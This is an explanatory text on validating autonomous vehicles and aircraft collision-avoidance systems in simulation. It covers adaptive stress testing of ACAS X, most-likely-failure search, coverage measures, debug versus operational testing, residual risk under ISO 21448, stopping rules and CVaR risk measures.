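A good search tool does provide some evidence when it fails. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the permitted scenarios include a failure, and the tool finds failures in 90% of comparable systems that have them. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that there is a failure drops to

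0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

The 90% has to be estimated from systems with known failures, and those failures may be easier to find. The 9% is the chance that a failure exists and doesn't indicate how often it would happen. If the search places no limits on how other drivers behave, the starting chance is 100%, because other drivers can always cause a crash, and an unsuccessful search can't reduce it.

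Corso and colleagues write that testers can deem a system safe if they find no failure "after adequate exploration". *Coverage measures* are meant to define "adequate". One of them, *dispersion*, is the radius of the largest ball in the scenario space that contains no tested scenario. Another, *star discrepancy*, is the largest difference between any region's share of the tests and its share of the total volume. Subtracting it from 1 gives a coverage score, which is close to 1 when the tests are evenly spread.

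Testing evenly spaced values of every quantity takes far too many runs. With ten quantities per scenario, a million runs allow only about four values of each, since 4¹⁰ is just over a million. For the cut-in with a gap of 5 to 60 metres, the tested gaps would be about 14 metres apart, and the car could fail at a gap in between. O'Kelly and colleagues' model of Interstate 80 has about 500 random quantities, and a million runs could cover only 20 of them, at two values each.

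A high score can also hide a large risk, because these measures count volume instead of probability. With a coverage score of 0.99, the untested 1% of the volume could contain half of all real traffic. The volume also depends on how the tester describes the scenario. The same region takes up a different share of the space if the tester uses a car's stopping distance instead of its speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

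Testers can also measure what share of situations, such as combinations of positions and speeds, the runs have reached. Many of these situations can never occur, and nobody knows exactly which, so a low score may mean either that the testing was poor or that many of the situations are impossible. One remedy is to stop testing when new runs no longer raise the score, but the score also stops rising when the search is stuck.

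Such measures show testers where they haven't looked. To estimate the risk that remains there, they would have to weight each region by how often the system will encounter it. Corso and colleagues list this as a third form of coverage, in which testing is complete once the estimated failure probability is below a limit with high confidence. This form addresses the risk but requires the base distribution, which falsification does not use.

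## Searching for the most likely failure

A worst-case search can always arrange a crash, because it ignores how rarely people drive or fly in the way the crash requires. Testers can keep the search but rank the failures by probability. They then look for the *most likely failure*, the failing scenario with the highest probability, or probability density, under the base distribution:

maximise p₀(x) over all scenarios x with f(x) ≤ γ.

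Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that searching for the most likely failure makes the failures found more relevant to engineers, because some failures are much more likely than others.

In the last section's example, an aircraft has to climb to avoid another, and a pilot who delays by more than 0.38 seconds breaks the separation requirement. Suppose pilots' delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 seconds, so longer delays are always rarer. The worst case is a pilot who waits at least 4.5 seconds. The most likely failure is a delay just over 0.38 seconds. The failure probability is the total probability of all delays above 0.38 seconds, which is about 2%. The most likely failure often barely breaks the requirement, as it does here, because more extreme behaviour is usually both rarer and more dangerous.

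### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues use *adaptive stress testing*. At each time step, a simulator normally draws a random *disturbance*, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's next command. Here, a search program chooses the disturbance instead. As in Liu and colleagues' traffic model, the probability of a run from a given start is the product of the probabilities p(xₜ | sₜ) of its steps, where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ is the situation at step t.

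The program learns by reinforcement learning, which maximises a sum of rewards, so the method replaces this product with a sum of logarithms. The rewards are:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance along the way
- a fixed bonus, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends safely, where d is the miss distance, such as the closest approach of two aircraft.

Of two failing runs, the more likely one scores higher. A run with one very unlikely disturbance can score higher than a run with several mildly unlikely ones. For example, nine disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 give a total log-probability of −15.4, while ten disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each give −23.0. The first run is about 2,000 times as likely as the second.

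The miss distance guides the search among safe runs, as robustness does in falsification. But the penalty for missing has to outweigh the log-probabilities, and whether it does can depend on the units. Suppose there is no bonus for failure, a failing run has a log-probability of −40, and a safe run with a miss distance of 600 feet has one of −10. With distance in feet, the runs score −40 and −610, so the search prefers the failure. With distance in kilometres, they score −40 and −10.2, so it prefers the safe run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) prevents this by adding a large fixed penalty for any run that ends without a failure.

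### Steering a simulator through its random seeds

Lee and colleagues tested collision-avoidance software that the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They therefore controlled the simulator only through its *random seeds*, the numbers used to initialize a random number generator. The same seed in the same situation always produces the same disturbance, and seeds picked at random produce disturbances with the probabilities given by the base distribution. The search program picks one seed per time step and can return to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds from the start.

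The program searches with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of the tree is a sequence of seeds:

1. Follow the tree from its root. At each point, try a new seed if the number tried there is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that point. After 2,000 visits this allows about 320 seeds.
2. Otherwise reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + 100·√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward that has followed that seed, and n is how often the program has tried it. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
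3. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the branch, and store the run if it has the highest total reward so far. Then start again.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the program can't make a promising gust slightly weaker. It can only keep the gust and vary what follows. In theory the search approaches the best possible run as the number of runs grows, but in practice it returns the best run it has found, which may not be the most likely failure or even a failure.

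### Near-collisions with ACAS X

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. Both systems instruct pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close.

In the main experiment, two aircraft carrying ACAS X met. A statistical model built from American radar data supplied their starting positions and the range of ordinary manoeuvres from which the search chose. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. A *near mid-air collision*, which is a breach of the separation requirement from the last section, counted as a failure.

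The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each position. It found them from 25 of 100 with three aircraft converging on one point, using 1,000 runs for each. Plain sampling found none when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time as the two-aircraft search.

The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search could force a near-collision, and the probability of failure is far lower. In about six million simulated encounters that used the same radar-based model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in 1.7 of every 10,000, roughly a thousandth of 18%. The two simulations weren't identical, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

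In one of the two-aircraft failures, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In other failures, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived from level flight just as the aircraft were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider these sudden manoeuvres even rarer than in their model, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

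The three-aircraft search found something closer to a design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, deciding which will climb and which will descend. Among three aircraft, one can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it then stays level and the others go around it. In these failures, all three received conflicting messages and then got identical instructions, which did not separate them vertically. The developers already knew about the problem, but the search found it without any information about how the coordination worked, which is good evidence that the method can find real faults.

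### Where a new system fails and the old one doesn't

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. In *differential adaptive stress testing*, the program runs a simulator for each system, both with the same seeds. It earns the usual rewards when ACAS X fails or comes close, and loses them when TCAS does. Once the two systems give different instructions, the situations diverge and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Some of the difference in outcome may therefore come from the manoeuvres rather than the instructions.

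They searched from 2,700 starting positions in each direction, with 3,000 runs per start, and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each.

| System that failed | System that did not | Failures among the 27,000 runs kept | Starting positions with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The starting positions are better evidence than the runs because several runs from one start may be small variations on the same encounter. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty. Plain simulation of large sets of encounters gave stronger evidence, with ACAS X having 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, depending on the set.

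The differential search was more useful for the individual encounters it produced. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before it intervenes, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts. In one of its failures, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and the instruction to level off came too late. In the same encounter, TCAS intervened earlier and kept the aircraft apart. In another encounter, where TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, TCAS instructed the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reversed the instruction shortly before they crossed. The original instruction might well have worked. Designers can weigh encounters like these against the number of alerts avoided if they also know how common each kind of encounter is.

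### Trucks, ships and language models

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, a car cut in ahead of the truck, and the disturbances were errors in the truck's perception of the car's position. The errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres, a figure based on an assumed sensor requirement rather than measurements.

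Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the 3/n rule puts the failure probability below 0.15%. A trained attacker caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but these were far from the most likely failures. Warner and colleagues also tried *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs found so far. It caused collisions in only about 3% of its 300 runs, but their log-density averaged −1,491, compared with −2,870 for the attacker's, a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in density. Collision timing may account for part of this gap, because log-density is summed only up to the moment of impact.

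The attacker had settled on a pattern of errors that first shifted the car's perceived position to the right, which served no useful purpose, and then to the left, which caused the collision. Because any failure earns it more reward than no failure, the attacker can learn an unlikely failure and never find a likelier one. Mark Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), describes a partial remedy, the *backwards algorithm*. It starts a new search near the end of a known failure and works back towards the beginning, which often yields a more likely version.

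Some recent work keeps the method's name but weakens the role of probability. Sitorus and colleagues trained an attacker to steer ships into a vessel under test. They used an assumed bell curve to penalise large changes of course, and they rewarded heading for an interception. Their search therefore favours smooth pursuits, which may not be likely. The attacker caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the vessel's software so that it dodged to port instead of starboard, the figure fell to 19, which could be mistaken for a large safety improvement. After they retrained the attacker on both versions, the figure was 55. Testers who compare software releases this way need to retrain the attacker for each release.

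In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) searched for the worst case without weighting scenarios by probability. They tested language models that drive a simulated car, using a search that removed sensor readings, added noise and reworded the prompt. The search's reward depends only on how uncertain or harmful the model's decisions become, though they note that testers could add a penalty for less likely sensor failures.

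### One path against ten thousand

Even a perfect search for the most likely failure can draw attention to the wrong problem. Suppose a car has two failure modes. Mode A is a single sequence of events with a probability of 1 in a million. In mode B, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at one of 100 moments and one of 100 walking speeds, and the car hits the pedestrian every time. Each of these 10,000 sequences has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

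The search returns A, which is 100 times as probable as any single path in B. But the probabilities of B's paths add up to 100 in a million, so B as a whole is 100 times as probable as A. Repairing A lowers the total probability of failure from 101 to 100 in a million.

Koren and colleagues write that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of failures, since all others are at most as likely. This is true of each failing path on its own. To bound the total probability of failure, a tester has to multiply the probability of the most likely path by the number of failing paths, which here gives about 1%, some 100 times the true figure. Even the bound on single paths holds only if the search found the most likely one. If the search had stopped at a path in B, the tester would conclude that no failure was more likely than 1 in 100 million, though A is 100 times more likely.

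The result also depends on how finely the tester describes the scenarios. With only 10 moments and 10 walking speeds, B consists of 100 paths, each with a probability of 1 in a million, and ties with A. With any coarser description, B comes first.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Any exact value has zero probability, so the search compares densities instead. A density is a probability per unit of some quantity, and the tester chooses the unit.

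The most likely failure can depend on which variable describes the runs. Suppose a car fails at speeds very close to 12 metres per second and very close to 28. The density of its speed under the base distribution is 0.02 per metre per second at the lower speed and 0.03 at the higher one, so the most likely failure is at 28. The same runs can also be described by stopping distance, which is v²/12 metres when braking from speed v at 6 metres per second squared. An extra metre per second adds about 2 metres to the stopping distance at the lower speed and 4.7 metres at the higher one, so the densities become 0.010 and 0.0064 per metre, and the most likely failure moves to 12 metres per second. The failure probability and the worst case are the same under both descriptions.

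Densities from different encounters are also hard to compare. Lee and colleagues give a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed before the pilot responded. They treat the density as an unnormalised measure of likelihood, so it doesn't mean that this happens once in 2 × 10¹⁷ encounters. The score for a run that fails after 48 seconds is the product of more densities than the score for one that fails after 36, so it can be lower merely because the run is longer.

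Replacing the log-probability with a simpler penalty can also change the ranking. To test a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues penalised each disturbance by its distance from the average in standard deviations. One disturbance of 4 standard deviations then gets a smaller penalty than four disturbances of 1.5, which total 6. Under a normal distribution, the log-probability penalty is half the square of the distance, so the single disturbance gets 8 and the four smaller ones total 4.5. The four smaller disturbances are about 33 times as likely, but they rank second under the simpler penalty.

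### From one failure to several

For a fixed description of the scenario, the most likely failure still helps with diagnosis. Suppose a scenario has 500 independent, normally distributed quantities, and the system fails when the first reaches 4.5 standard deviations above its mean. In the most likely failure, that quantity is at 4.5 and the other 499 are exactly average. Hardly any real failure looks like this, because the other quantities would also vary, but an engineer can see at once which quantity matters. The most likely failure is also a good place to centre an importance-sampling proposal.

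Testers need more than one result to learn about other failure modes. In the example above, keeping the ten best runs, as Lee and colleagues did, would return A and nine paths from B. The tester would learn that B exists but not how large it is. If A had ten paths, B would not appear. Testers can also reward the search for finding failures that differ from those it has already found. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), researchers testing autonomous electric ferries have moved towards methods that produce more varied and unexpected collisions.

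Diffusion-based failure sampling has the more ambitious aim of drawing failures in proportion to their probability. In the example, such a sample would contain about 100 failures from B for each one from A. Warner and colleagues obtained nine collisions this way from their 300 runs, too few to establish such proportions. Nine independent draws would have a 13% chance of missing even a mode responsible for a fifth of all failures.

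They also took 300 failures from adaptive stress testing and sorted them into three groups using *principal component analysis*, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. When they reconstructed a typical sequence of perception errors for each group and replayed it, the truck collided in every scenario they tried. An engineer can study three cases far more easily than 300. But all three came from an attacker that kept to one overall pattern, and grouping its results can't reveal failure modes it never reached.

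## What each result says about residual risk

A test programme can end with a failure found by a search, a search that found no failures, a low estimate of the failure probability, or a series of random tests that the system passed. These results support different conclusions about residual risk, and each conclusion depends on different premises.

| Result | What follows | Premises |
|---|---|---|
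| A search finds a failure | The system can fail in this way | The scenario can happen in operation, and the real system would behave as the simulated one did |
| A search finds no failure | The scenarios it ran are safe, and a failure elsewhere is less likely than before | The tester knows how often this search finds failures in similar systems that have them |
| A rare-event method gives a low estimate | The failure probability is close to the estimate | P₀ and the simulator are accurate, and the sampling reached every important failure mode |
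| The system passes n random tests | The failure probability is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence | The tests are independent draws from P₀, the software stays the same, and the testers notice every failure |

A failure found by search relies on the fewest assumptions, and combined with data on how often such scenarios occur, it can be enough to reject a system. Suppose a search finds that a car hits another one that cuts in 10 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, and fleet data show that 1 encounter in 100,000 is a cut-in at least that severe. If the car fails in all of those, its failure probability is at least 1 in 100,000 per encounter. A regulator who allows at most 1 in a million can reject the car without further tests. But a search can't put an upper limit on the failure probability, so finding and repairing failures is never enough to accept a system.

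A search that finds no failures is more informative the more likely it was to find any that exist. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, similarly relate the trust that a successful test deserves, for software in general, to the chance that a program reveals its faults during testing. As the earlier example showed, even a powerful search that finds nothing does not show how often a remaining failure would happen.

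Passing random tests doesn't show where the remaining failures lie, but the resulting bound on the failure probability covers failure modes that nobody has thought of, provided P₀ includes them. A rare-event estimate can be far lower than any bound from the same number of random tests, as long as the sampling has reached every important failure mode. The bound from random tests also depends on testers noticing failures. If they notice only half, it doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

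### The worst failure and the one that does more harm

None of the four results measures harm, and ranking failures by severity alone can lead engineers to fix the wrong one first. Suppose an automated car rolls into the car ahead at walking pace once in 10,000 encounters (mode A), causing an average of 0.01 serious injuries each time. Once in a billion encounters, it drives into a crowded bus stop (mode B) and causes 100. Ranking by severity puts mode B first, although mode A causes ten times as many serious injuries per encounter on average.

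| | Failures per billion encounters | Serious injuries per failure | Serious injuries per billion encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Mode B | 1 | 100 | 100 |

A worst-case search that scores by severity will return B. But A causes ten times as much expected harm as B, so repairing A removes 91% of the total, compared with 9% for repairing B.

This ranking depends on the estimate that B happens once in a billion encounters. If the true rate is above one in 100 million, B ranks above A. A tester can measure A's probability to within about 10% with a million random tests, which would produce about 100 such failures. Showing that B is rarer than one in 100 million would take 300 million random tests without a single case. Most testers would instead multiply several estimates together, which by itself understated the crash probability by a factor of eight in the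 earlier example of braking in wet and dry weather. A tenfold error in B's probability is therefore quite possible.

On these figures, engineers who have time for only one repair should choose A. If repairing B takes little effort, they should do that too, without waiting for a better estimate. Another reason to repair B is that a regulator may accept ten thousand failures of type A but not one of type B, even though the total harm is the same. Expected harm doesn't capture this difference. Werling and colleagues allow for it by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, so B has to meet its own limit.

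The 3/n bound is of little use here. Passing 30,000 random tests limits the failure probability to 1 in 10,000. If any of the remaining failures could be as bad as B, the expected harm could still reach 10 million serious injuries per billion encounters, about 9,000 times the true figure of 1,100.

### 5,000-year bugs

The number of failures found is also a poor guide to how much safer a system has become. Edward Adams of IBM studied how often individual faults in the company's large software systems caused trouble. Many were what software engineers now call *5,000-year bugs*, each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a thousand of them lowers the failure rate by as much as repairing one five-year bug. Zhao and colleagues put the share of 5,000-year bugs at over 60%, and Littlewood and Strigini put it at about a third. The higher figure may include slightly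 more frequent faults. Either way, a tester who is good at finding faults of every kind will spend much of the time on faults that users would almost never have encountered.

Such bugs can still matter. The 5,000 years are running time on one machine, and a fleet accumulates running time quickly. Robotaxis that together drive four million miles a week at an average of 25 mph accumulate about 950 years of driving each calendar year, so a 5,000-year bug would show up about once every five years. At that speed, 5,000 years is 1.1 billion miles, so a dozen such bugs that each killed someone every time would together equal the death rate of American drivers. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* makes the general point that individually improbable errors can together cause failures at a significant rate. Whether a 5,000-year bug deserves attention depends on how many others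 there are and how much harm each does.

### Delivered reliability

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) proposed judging a testing method by the failure probability that remains after engineers repair everything it finds. They used this measure to compare operational testing, which draws its tests from P₀, with debug testing.

Their unit is the *failure region*, a set of inputs that fail before a particular repair and work after it. This avoids having to define what counts as one bug, which is hard because two programmers may repair the same failure in quite different ways. Below, a "fault" is whatever one such repair removes.

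Each fault i has a *failure rate* qᵢ, the chance that a random input from P₀ triggers it, and a *detection rate* dᵢ, the chance that one debug test does. A fault survives t independent tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)ᵗ, and if it survives, it adds qᵢ to the failure probability. After debug testing and repair, therefore,

expected failure probability = q₁(1 − d₁)ᵗ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵗ + …

In operational testing, each fault's detection rate dᵢ equals its failure rate qᵢ. If there is only one fault, debug testing does better whenever d is greater than q. If a debug test costs more than an operational test, d must exceed q by roughly the same factor. For example, a track test that costs as much as 1,000 simulated random tests must be roughly 1,000 times as likely as one of them to reveal the fault.

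When a system has several faults, a testing method can keep finding failures and still leave the system less reliable than another method would. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". In their example, a program has one large fault that makes 1 run in 100 fail and five small faults that each make 1 run in 1,000 fail. Its failure probability is 1.5%, and the target is 1%. To reach the target, the testers have to find either the large fault or all five small ones, and they have six tests. Debug testers run one test on each part of the program that contains a fault, and have a 1% chance of finding the large one.

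| Testing | Chance of finding any fault | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug, certain to find every small fault | 100% | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance of finding each small fault | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug, 50% chance of finding each small fault | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Debug, certain to find four small faults, 1% chance of finding the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

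In the fourth row, the debug testers are 500 times as good as random testing at finding each small fault, and they almost always find a fault. But they are less likely to reach the target, because they have only one chance to find the large fault and random testing has six. On average they still leave a slightly lower failure probability, 1.24% compared with 1.44%. The better method can therefore depend on whether the tester wants a low average failure probability or a good chance of meeting a limit, and for a safety-critical system the limit is usually what matters.

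Which method is better can also change as testing goes on. In another example, a program has 20 faults. One makes 1 run in 1,000 fail, and debug testing finds it easily. The other 19 each make 1 run in 10,000 fail, and debug testing hardly ever finds them. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The methods are equal at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 the figures are 0.0019 with debug testing and 0.0007 with operational testing. Testers can't predict when operational testing will overtake debug testing, because that depends on faults they haven't found.

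The same calculation works for harm if each qᵢ is multiplied by the harm per failure. In the example with two failure modes, 100,000 random tests are almost certain to find A and miss B. Repairing A leaves 100 serious injuries per billion encounters. If a worst-case search finds only B, repairing B leaves 1,000. But if B's true probability is 1 in 10 million, random testing leaves about 9,900, while the worst-case search still leaves 1,000.

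Frankl and colleagues assume that every repair removes the whole fault and adds no new one. They admit that this is generous, and it may favour debug testing in particular. A tester who has been looking at one kind of situation may repair the fault only there. For example, a tester might discover during a cut-in that a car overlooks dark vehicles at dusk. Changing only how the car handles cut-ins would leave it just as likely to hit a dark vehicle parked at the roadside.

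Results also vary between programs, so the average doesn't help someone who has to approve one particular system. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) extended the comparison to programs of varying quality. According to Frankl and colleagues, early results from this work suggested that debug testing can be better on average but more often leave a program with an unacceptably high failure probability.

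Directed search is the only realistic way to further improve a system that is already very reliable, because a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault with a failure rate of 1 in a billion. However, directed search can't demonstrate that the system has improved, and it will achieve nothing if it is aimed at the wrong places.

### Random and scenario-based testing of vehicles

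Zhao and colleagues applied the model to automated vehicles. In their version, scenario-based testing divides the operational design domain into logical scenarios, such as cut-ins and pedestrian crossings, and gives each the same number of tests. Random testing draws scenarios from P₀, as driving on public roads does. They conclude that neither method is always better, and a numerical example shows why.

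Suppose a car has one fault, which makes it fail in 1 encounter in a million. The fault affects only one of 100 logical scenarios, and the testers can run a million tests. Random testing misses the fault with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 37%, whichever scenario it affects. Scenario-based testing runs 10,000 tests on each logical scenario, so its chance of finding the fault depends on how often the car fails in the affected scenario.

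| Exposure of the failing logical scenario | Failures within it | Scenario-based testing misses the fault | Random testing misses the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | Almost never | 37% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 98% | 37% |

When the failing logical scenario is rare, random testing gives it about 100 of the million tests, and scenario-based testing gives it 10,000. When it makes up half of all encounters, random testing gives it 500,000 tests, while scenario-based testing still gives it 10,000 and runs the other 990,000 on scenarios that have no failures. The methods are equal when the exposure is 1%, because scenario-based testing gives each logical scenario 1% of the tests. In the last row, the expected failure probability after repair is 0.98 in a million with scenario-based testing and 0.37 in a million with random testing.

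This comparison assumes that scenario-based testers sample situations within each logical scenario as often as they occur in real traffic. A search would concentrate on the dangerous part. In the last row, it would have to hit the fault 50 times as often per test as ordinary sampling to make up for running a fiftieth as many tests. That is fairly easy for a hard-braking failure that a search can approach step by step. It is much harder if the failure gives no warning, such as a camera misreading one particular advertisement, because nearby scenarios then look safe.

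Testers don't know in advance which row applies to them. Frankl and colleagues warn against relying on testers' opinion of their own skill. They suggest that large organisations measure how their directed tests have compared with operational testing in past projects. A carmaker could do this by recording, for each fault found on the road, how often its scenario occurs and why earlier tests missed it.

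### Known failures, undiscovered failures and model error

The risk that remains after repair has three parts. Some comes from *known rare failures*, which engineers can't repair or have decided to accept. Some comes from *undiscovered failures*, which the tests could have revealed but didn't. The rest comes from *model error*, where P₀ omits or misjudges some of what happens on the road, or the simulator behaves differently from the real system.

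More simulated testing can reduce only the second of these parts, the limit on undiscovered failures. Suppose a car has a known failure mode with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and its only failures in 30 million random simulated tests are of that kind. The 3/n rule then limits the probability of undiscovered failures to another 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that 1 real encounter in a million is of a type the model lacks, and the car fails in half of those. That adds 5 in 10 million, for a total of at most 7 in 10 million. Ten times as many simulated tests would lower that limit only to 6.1 in 10 million.

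Only comparison with the real world can reveal model error. Zhao and colleagues propose a test of how far risk estimates from simulated and real driving may differ. A later section explains the test.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the international standard for the *safety of the intended functionality* of road vehicles, makes a related distinction. It covers dangers that arise although no part has broken, for example when a car's software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A draft (ISO, 2021) labels known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown hazardous ones Area 3. The final standard requires manufacturers to evaluate the residual risk from each of these two areas separately.

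Known rare failures belong to Area 2 and undiscovered ones to Area 3. Model error can affect both areas. An event that the model omits is in Area 3, but a familiar hazard whose exposure someone has underestimated tenfold is in Area 2, where it may get less attention than it deserves.

The areas also reflect the number of scenarios, not their probabilities. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF? (2023)* describes the standard's goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, and states that fewer hazardous scenarios lead to a lower risk. How much lower depends on how probable the removed scenarios were. Suppose a search discovers 1,000 hazardous scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in a trillion. Discovering them moves them from Area 3 to Area 2 but doesn't change the risk. Even if engineers fix them all, the failure probability falls by only 1 in a billion.

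The standard leaves manufacturers to set their own numerical limits for residual risk. They choose an *acceptance criterion*, such as no more than one accident in a given distance, and derive from it a *validation target*, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that the definitions behind these terms are too loose for exact calculation. The standard defines risk in terms of harm to people, but also applies acceptance criteria to hazardous behaviour, which it never defines. Two manufacturers could therefore count different events and both report meeting the same limit. Putze and colleagues suggest a non-circular definition of hazardous behaviour, as behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm, but manufacturers would still have to decide which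 behaviour to count, much as testers have to choose the threshold γ.

### When to stop testing

Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept. For random tests, the 3/n bound means that if the assessors accept at most A events per kilometre, the system has to cover 3/A kilometres without one.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that brakes when nothing is there. The acceptable rate of such braking is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which is cautious because most needless braking doesn't cause a crash. If people had one such collision every two million kilometres, an invented figure, the system would have to drive six million kilometres without braking needlessly. This distance counts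 only if the test drives cover the situations the car can be expected to meet in its lifetime. The paper reviews many proposals for reducing the distance and finds substantial gaps in all of them, and none can fully replace driving on real roads.

The rule also requires testers to fix the distance, or the number of tests, in advance. Suppose a tester who wants to show a failure probability of at most 1 in a million plans 3 million tests, extends them to 4.7 million after one failure, and extends them again to 6.3 million after a second. These are the first section's numbers for zero, one and two failures. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in a million passes at one of these three points 9.4% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%.

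Many testers repair each failure and start counting successes again from zero, which discards the evidence that the failure gave about the quality of the whole system. If the repairs achieve nothing, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and after 14 attempts it will more likely than not have passed once. Testers cannot simply keep the earlier successes either, because the repair may have added a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system needs a long period of further use before testers can be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before the failure. Testers also need new random scenarios after a repair, because engineers may have adjusted the system to pass the old ones.

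*WM-Cov (2026)* proposes a rule for when to stop a search in simulators that use a learned model to generate traffic. Testing may stop when recent runs have added little coverage and revealed few new failure modes, and the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow. The share of runs with simulation errors must also be low, and no required scenario category may have unresolved gaps.

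This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop testing, but it can't establish that a car is safe. A narrow interval around a failure probability of 10% meets the condition as well as one around a probability of 1 in a million. Finding no new failure modes is also weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 random tests reveal none, the modes not yet seen could still have a combined probability of up to 3 in 1,000. If the tests come from a search, there is no such limit. To turn the rule into a safety criterion, testers would have to require the top of the interval to be below the acceptable risk.

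A single indicator can mislead testers even when their only aim is to complete the search. *Make Full Use of Testing Information (2025)* tested a stopping rule on cut-ins described by three quantities, checking two indicators after 500 runs and then every 250. One indicator passed its threshold of 0.9 several times while a separate reference score, used only to check the rule, was still low. The second indicator kept the search from stopping too early. Both indicators met their criteria after 2,750 runs, just as the reference score reached 0.9. Obtaining such a reference score is practical when a scenario has three quantities, but not when it has hundreds.

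## Measures between the average and the worst case

In the last section's example, a car's failure mode A occurs once in 10,000 encounters and causes an average of 0.01 serious injuries each time, while mode B occurs once in a billion encounters and causes 100. A tester would repair A first to reduce average harm, but B first to reduce the worst-case harm. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, treat these two measures as the ends of a range. They doubt that passengers would be much reassured to hear that a car doesn't crash on average. But a car whose only aim was to avoid every possible crash would have to stay parked.

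### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let Z be the harm in an encounter drawn from P₀, and let a be a share of encounters, such as 1%. The *value at risk* is the lowest level that harm exceeds in no more than a share a of encounters:

VaRₐ = the smallest z for which P₀(Z > z) ≤ a.

The *conditional value at risk*, CVaRₐ, is the average harm in the worst fraction a of encounters. For a safety measure such as f, where lower values are more dangerous, testers average the lowest values instead. The table gives both measures for the car with modes A and B, in serious injuries per encounter.

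| Worst share of encounters, a | VaR | CVaR | CVaR after repairing A | CVaR after repairing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

When the share a is all encounters, CVaR is the expected harm, and repairing A lowers it more than repairing B does. When a is 1 in a billion, CVaR is the harm in the worst case, and only repairing B lowers it. The two repairs lower CVaR equally when a is 1 in 100,000, so a tester who picks a smaller share is in effect choosing to repair B first.

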